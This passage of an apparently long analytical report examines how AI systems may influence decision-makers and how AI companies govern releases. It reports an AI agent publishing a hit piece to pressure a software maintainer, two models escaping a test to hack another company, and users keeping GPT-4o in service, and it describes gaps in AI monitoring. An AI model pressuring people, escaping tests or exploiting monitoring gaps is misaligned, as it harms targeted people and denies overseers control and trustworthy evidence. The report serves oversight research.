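In February 2026, an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular code library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because, as PC Gamer reported, the task was open only to human contributors. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post ran to about 1,100 words. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had researched him, got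 some facts wrong, and tried to shame him into accepting its code.

The agent didn't succeed and later published an apology. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already knew that the author was an AI, had experimented with similar agents, and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. He spent hours that day writing a public reply, which he thought had worked "for now". The news site Ars Technica still muddled the record by covering the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said, which it admitted an AI had fabricated.

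Both this attack and Mythos 5's were clumsy and took place in public, where other programmers could see them. The two maintainers had little to lose by saying no. A minister's AI assistant, by contrast, would work in private with someone who already relied on it. The two failures are also a biased sample, because a maintainer fooled by a fake colleague might never have found out and so would have had nothing to report.

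The agent's motive is even less clear than Mythos 5's, because no outsider has its full records. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own through a user's accounts. Shambaugh worked out from the agent's public activity that it had run day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that period, which suggests no human was typing.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reading the post. The operator said the experiment was meant to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and that when the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a programming "God" and included instructions not to back down if it was right and not to be unpleasant to people. The agent could edit the file, and the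 operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These are one well-informed person's guesses, and no one can verify the operator's account. A rule that the operator must approve each post could have stopped the attack if the agent acted alone, but not if the operator wanted it.

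## Leaders who consulted chatbots and people who took an AI's side

The two software maintainers had no reason to trust the agents pressing them. Leaders who choose to consult a chatbot usually trust it at least a little, so their cases are more like the minister's. A case can document up to four things: access (the person consulted the AI or read what it wrote), trust in the answer, influence on a decision, and harm from that decision. Most of the political cases document little beyond access. Influence is easier to see in two cases outside politics, where people sided with an AI model against the company that ran it.

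### Trump and Grok

In December 2025, Elon Musk visited President Donald Trump in the Oval Office for a meeting that stayed secret until the following October. *What Trump Has Built*, a Time magazine profile (Cortellessa, 2026), reported that Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy.

At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs. According to the profile, as quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. The next month, Trump ordered the mission that captured Maduro.

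The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official who was in the room. Outsiders can't judge that official's motives, and no transcript is public. Other unnamed officials said Trump called Grok "ingenious". Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that Time carried no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI.

It also doesn't show that the answer changed anything. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The strikes on boats had already begun, and Trump asked for a forecast, not a recommendation. A forecast of celebrations could still have removed a reason to hesitate. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the petition, and a favorable forecast might likewise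 be enough to sway a president who was already inclined to act.

Some retellings presented a possible influence as proven. *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) did so in its headline. *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (Raw Story, 2026) attributes Trump's fixed views on AI policy to his use of Grok, but the aide it quotes says only that Trump didn't seem to care about polling on AI and that "It's hard to convince him to do anything at this point". If the aide is right, Trump would be hard for chatbots to convince too, unless he listens to them differently than he listens to aides.

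The better-supported part of the story is how Grok seems to have gained his trust. In Rushing's scenario, the assistant earns the politician's trust by being right about an infrastructure bill. Here, Grok correctly predicted that people would celebrate after the capture, but that was easy to predict. Suppose a good adviser would have made the same prediction 90 per cent of the time and a poor adviser 80 per cent of the time. Someone who first thought Grok was equally likely to be either should raise their estimate that it is a good adviser from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

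Other chatbots did badly on an even simpler question about the same event. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes a Wired article, reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity denied the capture on the day it happened. Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which suggests it was relying on old information. A president who had tested those two chatbots that day would have formed the opposite impression of AI.

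Grok's owner was also present at the meeting, and xAI's staff have changed Grok's political answers before. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed Grok's standing instructions without approval. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that three months later Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and that xAI blamed another unauthorised change. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone adjusted Grok's answers about Venezuela. But these incidents show that one employee could change Grok's answers for all its users, and a president talking to it would have had no way to notice.

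### The request for Trump's chatbot records

On 28 October 2026, the senior Democrats on two committees of the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to ask Trump whether he had been taking advice from Grok. In their letter, which House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) published, they told him to preserve every prompt that he, his staff or his advisers had submitted to a chatbot in their official duties, along with the answers. The demand covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok. Cortellessa (2026) reports in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* that they also asked for a briefing by 11 November. According to AFP, they wanted it to cover security safeguards, classified information and outside companies' access to the conversations.

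The White House's only public reply seems to be an official's remark to Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law. Which records that covers depends on what the administration thinks the law requires. According to *House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief Defending Watergate Era Law*, the Justice Department had concluded in April that the Presidential Records Act, the law Raskin and Garcia rely on, is unconstitutional. Bruggeman and Charalambous (2026), in *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping policy*, report that senators fear the White House's new policy would let it unlawfully destroy important records.

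Historians sued to keep the law in force. A brief by 106 Members of Congress (2026) supports them in the government's appeal, which the court scheduled for argument on 16 October. Democrats won the House in November, so Raskin and Garcia may soon have more power to pursue the question themselves. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings on AI and issue subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026).

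The letter makes a thin account sound more definite. Time's source described a question about how people would react, which the letter presents as Trump consulting Grok "but not Congress" on a military deployment. The two politicians have good reason to want the records, but they also have a partisan reason to assume what the records would show.

### Two answers from Gemini

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly shared an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his position in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that opposition politicians criticised Lee for relying on a chatbot in a constitutional matter. Lee's office replied that he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

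Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, then asked Gemini about the issue herself. She received a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the officials' attendance could threaten their agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable response.

The two answers may not conflict. Suppose one person asks whether the law allows an agency head to attend, and another asks whether attendance could endanger the agency's independence. A good lawyer could answer yes to both. If Gemini did the same, each person could present an accurate answer as Gemini's verdict on the whole dispute.

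Some of the difference could be due to chance rather than framing. Han cites the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can give different responses to identical questions. To test this, someone could put each politician's exact wording to the same version of Gemini twenty times. If Lee's wording nearly always produced support and Na's nearly always produced a warning, the wording would be responsible. If both produced a mixture, each politician might have published a favorable response they got by chance.

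Either way, the user steered the conversation at least as much as the AI did. In the mathematical model of persuasion, the sender gains by choosing which test to run, and a leader who chooses the question has a similar advantage over everyone who sees only the answer. Leaders can also mislead themselves by how they choose their questions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people only had to tell the AI which way they were leaning to get more arguments for that side.

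If a minister's aide asks a chatbot a question and pastes the reply into a briefing, the minister may never see the question. The aide can word it to get the answer he wants, even from an honest, unmodified model. The minister might trust that answer more than the aide's own opinion because it appears to come from a neutral machine.

### Legislators, staff and the Pentagon

Some American legislators talk openly about using chatbots. Senator Tommy Tuberville told The Washington Post that he uses ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the government's health insurance programmes. Han reports that when reporters asked Trump in September 2026 how he uses AI, he confirmed that he uses it but said, "Well, I don't want to tell you that".

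Tuberville's account is reliable evidence of access, since he had no obvious reason to invent it. Learning the basics of a programme may matter more than asking how to vote on it, because a senator may not have a settled view yet and can't easily check a second source while driving.

AI can also reach political leaders through their staff. The office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna accidentally left text generated by Claude in a summary attached to an amendment to a defence bill. Luna defended her staff's use of AI. The case came to light only because somebody forgot to delete a few lines, so other offices' documents may contain as much AI-written text with no visible sign of it.

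In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. On 9 February six Democratic senators wrote to ask him whether the department had compared Grok with other systems first, and whether any outside company could see the department's prompts and Grok's outputs (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). SpaceX, which had just acquired Grok's developer, xAI, already sold services to the department. Anyone able to read a department's prompts would learn what its officials were worried about and what they didn't know. Information of that kind made OpenAI's o3 much more persuasive in Moore and colleagues' experiment.

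The civilian side of government has also tried Grok. FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government* covers a request for information about tests of Grok at the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies. The evidence for wartime use is weaker. *Стало відомо, що Grok підбурював Трампа до захоплення президента Венесуели* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian retelling of American reports. It states that the Pentagon's head of AI said in June that the military had used a government version of Grok for strikes in the war with Iran.

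Raskin and Garcia's letter cites two military episodes that come closer to showing influence. In one, according to CNN's unnamed sources, an intelligence report alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

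In this case, an AI's false statement reached commanders through a person they trusted and nearly caused a confrontation with China, but it was corrected in time. As far as the account shows, it was an ordinary error, and no one was trying to persuade anybody. It is still the closest recorded match to the minister's office, because the commanders read a colleague's report and had no reason to think of it as AI advice.

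In the other episode, a US strike hit a school in Iran and killed at least 123 children. Bloomberg reported that the military's over-reliance on AI was partly to blame. AFP treats the claim as an allegation and notes that neither episode establishes a role for Grok. People can also give a system's output too much weight without any attempt to persuade them.

### Changing what chatbots say about politics

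Current chatbots search the internet for recent information, so a person can influence a chatbot's users by changing what it finds, without having access to the chatbot itself. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes a new industry, called answer engine optimisation, that helps political candidates do this.

Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, used a tool called CampSight to find out how chatbots described him. It advised him to improve his website and his entries on reference sites, and to post on Reddit. When asked whom to support, a chatbot had recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added questions and answers about himself to his website, the chatbot favoured him.

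Lakins presumably hadn't changed, but a voter who asked on two different days could have received opposite recommendations without learning why. The evidence is one before-and-after comparison, though, and a chatbot might have changed its answer anyway. A candidate who describes his own policies also isn't being dishonest.

The same method could influence a minister. If a company wanted to sell her an air-defence system and knew that her staff used an assistant that searches the web, it could publish a dozen favourable technical pages under different names. Even an accurate summary of these pages could mislead her, because all twelve would give the company's opinion. The method should work best on obscure subjects, where a few new pages make up much of what a search can find, such as a local primary or perhaps the performance of a particular radar.

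Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots' political answers, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. That speed makes the effect of false edits harder to catch. Wikipedia's volunteers often remove such edits, but a minister's aide who asked the chatbot before they did would get the false version, and by evening the page might show nothing unusual.

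Some publishers already seem to be preparing for this audience. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual accuracy had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones. The firm sells advice on the subject, so it has an interest in the finding. Tim Chambers, who works there, expects people who spread disinformation to be early adopters. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor who studies AI and democracy, stresses that the process is hard to control because models change often and unpredictably.

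Chatbots also make political errors when nobody has manipulated them. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found errors in more than a third of AI answers about the vote, including invented candidates and financial scandals. An investigator who found a false claim in a minister's briefing would therefore have to consider ordinary error before suspecting an attack.

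### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine worked on responsible AI at Google. In late 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased conversational model, for discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient, that is, that it had feelings and experiences. In 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this. Managers who looked into his claim rejected it.

Nitasha Tiku reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022) that Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July 2022. In Steven Levy's *Blake Lemoine Says Google's LaMDA AI Faces 'Bigotry'* (2022), Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had only brought one to his house to talk to it.

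Blake Lemoine wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. This would have given the model a veto over its overseers' tests, though he wasn't asking Google to release it. In the AI-box game, the player acting as the AI tries to get this kind of result, but Lemoine's real job was at risk.

Lemoine's own accounts are the main source. They document his beliefs and actions well but are weaker evidence about what the model did. The published interview combines several conversations that he edited, and some of his questions were leading. In one, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and LaMDA agreed.

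When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said that she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot it thought she wanted. His explanation undermines his own evidence, because the way he treated LaMDA could have shaped its answers to him too. As with Lee and Na, two people got opposite answers from one system after approaching it differently. Nothing in the record suggests that LaMDA had planned to win Lemoine over or pursued any goal from one conversation to the next.

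Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. A rate of one in several hundred was low enough to protect Google because Lemoine couldn't change LaMDA's permissions by himself. The same rate would be much less reassuring in a company where any one of several hundred people could change a model's permissions alone. The rate may also have changed, because far more employees have since talked to far more capable models.

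### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI's customers had more success than Lemoine. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the previous default model, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that they had lost a tool they depended on, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

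This is a rare recorded case in which people's attachment to a model changed a release decision. It is well sourced, since OpenAI publicly announced both the removal and the return of GPT-4o. The overseers themselves may not have been attached to the model, but paying customers were threatening to leave. Similar customer pressure has forced companies to bring back soft drinks.

No one has shown that GPT-4o asked its users to protest or predicted that they would. Training on users' ratings can explain the protests more simply, because it favours models that users like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and traced this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people then defend the models they like best, those models stay in service longer, which would favour likeable models over safer ones even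 if no model had the goal of surviving.

The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was hundreds of thousands of people. Many protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

Whether the delay did harm is disputed. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged suicides and delusions, and the company denies responsibility. Some of the alleged harm happened before protests first kept the model in use in August 2025. The protests can be responsible only for any harm it did in the extra six months.

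### Which links each case documents

| Case | Best source | Access | Trust | Influence on a decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Grok | One unnamed official who was present | Yes | Yes, from unnamed officials | Not shown | Not shown |
| Lee and Gemini | Lee's own publication | Yes | Enough to cite it in public | His office denies it | None shown |
| Tuberville and ChatGPT | His own statement | Yes | Some | Not shown | None shown |
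| Luna's staff and Claude | Text in an official document | Yes | Some | Only on the wording of a summary | None shown |
| Pentagon and Grok | Official announcement | Yes | Enough to adopt it | Not shown | Not shown |
| Report on the Chinese ship | Unnamed sources | Yes, through an analyst | Yes | Yes, until officials found the error | Narrowly avoided |
| Strike on the Iranian school | Press investigation | Alleged | Alleged over-reliance | Alleged | At least 123 children killed |
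| Lloyd's website | The candidate's account and two chatbot answers | To voters, potentially | Not shown | Not shown | None shown |
| Lemoine and LaMDA | His own accounts and Google's statements | Yes | Yes | On him, but not on Google | He lost his job |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's announcements | Yes | Yes, among users | Yes, through customers | Disputed in court |

Little was at stake in most of the best-sourced cases. The evidence for the highest-stakes cases comes from unnamed officials or from reporting on secret operations. None of the ten cases shows an AI that set out to produce the decision.

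### Why successful persuasion would leave little trace

A complete transcript of Trump's conversation with Grok would show what he asked and what it answered, but not what he would have done without the answer. Suppose 100 leaders face similar decisions, and 60 of them would approve an operation without consulting an AI. If an AI's advice raises that number to 70, it has caused one in seven of the approvals. All 70 leaders might have read the same advice and given the same reasons afterwards, so the records of any one case couldn't show whether the advice changed that leader's decision.

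Many conversations leave no official file. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they don't create records of their AI use. If a senator talks to ChatGPT in a car, the only copy of the conversation may be in a personal account. If an aide rewrites a chatbot's argument in a memo, the archive will contain the memo but may not contain the conversation.

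The people involved also have reasons to misreport what happened. A leader who followed an AI's advice may prefer to take the credit, or may honestly remember the idea as their own. If the decision fails, they might blame the chatbot instead. Officials who opposed the decision have a motive from the start to exaggerate the AI's role, which is one reason to be careful with a single anonymous source.

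The lack of known cases in which AI swayed an important decision is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. If AI had swayed 20 such decisions, and each had a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, there would be a 36 per cent chance that the public had heard of none of them. These figures are only an illustration, and they don't make hidden cases likely. But if the chance of discovery were that low, an empty record would be almost as likely after several successes as after none.

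Investigators could try to reconstruct a leader's conversation with a chatbot by asking the same question again, but they would need the same version of the model, the same hidden instructions and the same web pages. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, xAI's staff changed Grok's instructions at least twice in 2025 without approval, and a Wikipedia edit can appear in a chatbot's answer in 12 minutes. If investigators repeated the question a year after the decision, they might get a different answer and wouldn't know whether the first one had resulted from a mistake, manipulation or chance.

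## How release and policy decisions are made, and what protects them

Successful persuasion may leave little trace, so the best protection is a decision procedure that makes people hard to mislead. For the people who decide whether to release an AI, that procedure is mostly company policy, which the company can change. Political leaders depend more on advisers, rivals and record-keeping laws, all of which predate chatbots.

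### Who approves a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

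Other people can object. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, to the officer or someone else. The trust can request an outside review, but it didn't do so for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The policy requires one only if a model reaches the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information.

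Internal use can start before any of this. When Anthropic decides that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Mowshowitz describes a separate, much shorter review before internal use begins, but it consists mostly of discussions among key people and relies largely on tests of earlier versions of the model.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, its strongest model, to the public. That protects outsiders, but employees still use Model 2, and they are the people a misaligned model would most need to persuade.

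Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was preparing a new version of the framework. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

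Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a safety case, meaning a written argument that the risks are acceptable, for any model that reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds. A corporate governance body must judge the safety case adequate before general release.

In all three companies, the people who decide on a release work for the organisation that profits from it, and they rely mainly on an argument their own staff prepared. This resembles the mathematical model, in which a sender who wants a release designs the test.

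### AI systems that help produce the evidence

Anthropic now uses AI to check much of what its AI does. Mowshowitz reports that two Claude models search records of employees' work with Claude for signs of deception or sabotage. A second stage filters the warnings, and each week researchers read about 50 of those that remain. The filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine warnings. Claude also reviews changes to the company's code and judges whether training tasks might teach a model to seek power.

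Anthropic's monitoring is poorly suited to detecting persuasion, because a model can talk an employee into something without using any tools. According to Mowshowitz, the monitoring skips every step in which the model doesn't use a tool, for example to run a program, on the theory that such a step can't be dangerous. Anthropic keeps records of most of the use it doesn't monitor, so a suspicious investigator could read the conversation later.

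Using people instead of AI would often be impossible. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off safety filters for about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read the contractors' side of the conversations to find out what they had asked. At one minute per exchange, reading them would have taken one person about 1,100 working years.

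The AI reviewers might favour a particular result, as Claude models did when they gave false labels in Lynch and colleagues' tests. A Risk Report based on such labels could mislead everyone who has to approve it.

Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI can replace a company's researchers, the company should apply very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it on its own. Anthropic thinks its models haven't reached that level, but they already do enough of the checking that manipulated evidence would matter. As a simple precaution, people could recheck a random sample of the AI's labels, including cases it marked as harmless.

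### How the rules treat persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category and kept three others: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release. Because terms of service bind only customers, these measures could deter people from misusing a model but do nothing about a misaligned model.

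Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. This omission matters for persuasion because, in Kowal and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmful examples removed nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals to argue for harmful claims.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risks, and OpenAI says the framework focuses on specific regulatory obligations, so European rules probably explain why OpenAI has a formal policy on manipulation again.

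The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Its definition extends to high-stakes decision-makers, so it covers the minister's assistant well. It might also cover a model that misleads a safety team, although it doesn't specify whether an AI company's employees count as high-stakes decision-makers.

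Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that would reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues' study of Gemini 3 Pro offers some relevant evidence, but its participants were members of the public, so it can't show whether the model could manipulate a minister.

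Anthropic's policy has no threshold for persuasive skill, but its risk reports do cover the minister's scenario, which they call "decision sabotage within major governments". The February 2026 report describes a model that shapes the information reaching important decision-makers to gain more freedom or serve some other interest of its own. Apart from the risk from use at leading AI companies, the report attributes a large majority of the risk to governments.

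The report gives three reasons to think this risk is small:

| Reason | Anthropic's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 has no consistent goals that would lead it to do this | Strong | Only "a few very lightweight assessments" covered behaviour in government settings |
| Governments adopt new technology cautiously | Moderate | Adoption can speed up |
| Officials would probably notice clumsy reasoning or strange advice | Weak | Anthropic sees much less of what its models do in government than in its own offices |

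The second reason already looks weaker than it did in February, because the Pentagon has adopted Grok and Trump reportedly consulted it about Venezuela. Anthropic said it would need to reconsider its assessment if credible evidence showed that a government using Claude relied on any language model enough for the model to heavily influence high-stakes decisions. The report about Trump describes a conversation rather than heavy reliance, so it doesn't meet that condition.

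Anthropic also tested Claude Gov, a version for classified work that it had trained to refuse less often. Claude Gov cooperated with apparent misuse more than the ordinary model did, sometimes in ways Anthropic hadn't intended, but showed little or no change in deception or sabotage.

Anthropic's April 2026 update excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse from its analysis of misalignment. It would cover an assistant that misled a minister for its own purposes, but not one acting for a foreign intelligence service. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold does roughly the opposite, covering the second case but not the first. The August 2026 report kept the government scenario, and Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent hacking incidents.

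### Joint approval

Requiring several people to approve a release makes it harder for an AI to sway the decision, because it has to persuade all of them. As the earlier calculation showed, most of this benefit disappears if they all rely on one report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer both receive the same Risk Report, so one well-hidden error could mislead them both. Giving one of them the original test results, and a separate team to analyse those results, would make the second approval a stronger check.

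The experimental support is indirect. In Carro and colleagues' study, combining people's separate votes improved accuracy, but discussion didn't. The participants were judging general scientific questions, and no employer had a stake in the answers.

### Fixed delays

A delay gives people time to correct an error before it does damage, which addresses the fifth premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants legislation to require this delay and outside testing, and to let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

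The 60-to-90-day wait would apply to use inside the company, where a model can most influence its overseers and successors. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly people find problems. U.S. Rep. Casar's office published a letter about incidents in which Anthropic's models had attacked real targets during tests. Anthropic says the earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. It started reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so a 90-day wait that began in April could have ended before the review began.

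Delaying a release would probably be more useful if some people used the model under close supervision during the delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low. But METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators can't have evidence from public use before a release, but limited use would provide some of the same information.

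Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that established companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, which could mean that they share his fears or that the leading companies all stand to gain. Sacks is right that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules. That is a reason to have someone else draft them, but it doesn't show that waiting would fail to catch errors.

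Rivals who don't have to wait are a bigger practical problem. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company is two months behind, so a 60-day wait would use up the American company's whole lead. An overseer at the American company would hear good arguments for an exception from colleagues as well as from the model.

### Criteria written in advance

It is harder to persuade a company to release an AI if the company has already written down what would stop the release. The persuader then has to show that the AI meets the standard, or get the company to change the standard, rather than just argue well when the decision is made. A written standard also works against the second premise. In the mathematical model, a higher threshold forces the persuader to provide a better test.

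OpenAI's rules on hacking show that such criteria can have real consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and therefore needed stronger safeguards. In August, when it looked possible that Astra would meet the threshold, the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

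But somebody still has to decide whether a model has reached a policy's threshold. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*, reports that some experts thought the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's policy required pausing their development. A persuasive model, or an employee who wants to continue development, could argue that a particular incident doesn't meet the threshold.

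A company can also change its criteria. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with plans for itself and recommendations for the industry. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may be true, but a misaligned model could make the same argument at almost any time.

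Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of the policy between February and May, and a fifth took effect in July. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one that let the trust request outside reviews. Another redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The board must approve every change after consulting the trust, so a model would have to influence more than one executive.

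Mowshowitz expects leading companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model hasn't crossed one. This leaves the decision with people who may be wrong about what is harmless. Companies could keep some of this flexibility by applying each change only to later models, so that nobody could change a threshold to allow the current model's release.

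### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can correct a company's mistakes, which bears on the fifth premise, and can test how a model tends to behave, which bears on the third. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to bank examiners who work on-site. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

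OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, but METR's earlier work for Anthropic is encouraging. METR's review of the February report found several of Anthropic's supporting claims about sabotage weak without more analysis. A METR employee also found new ways to get around the company's internal monitoring. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise other parts of the report in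 response to the review process.

That last review appeared in May, three months after the report, so it could improve the argument but couldn't affect the original decision. Evaluators inside the company can raise problems earlier, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and at OpenAI the company's leaders do.

Evaluators can be misled too, especially if they use the same AI to read the same records. They should be harder to mislead if they choose some of their tests after the company has finished its own, because neither the company nor the model could then prepare for them. METR now works with both companies, which lets it compare them, but a problem that METR tends to miss could go undetected at both.

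### Advisers and records for political leaders

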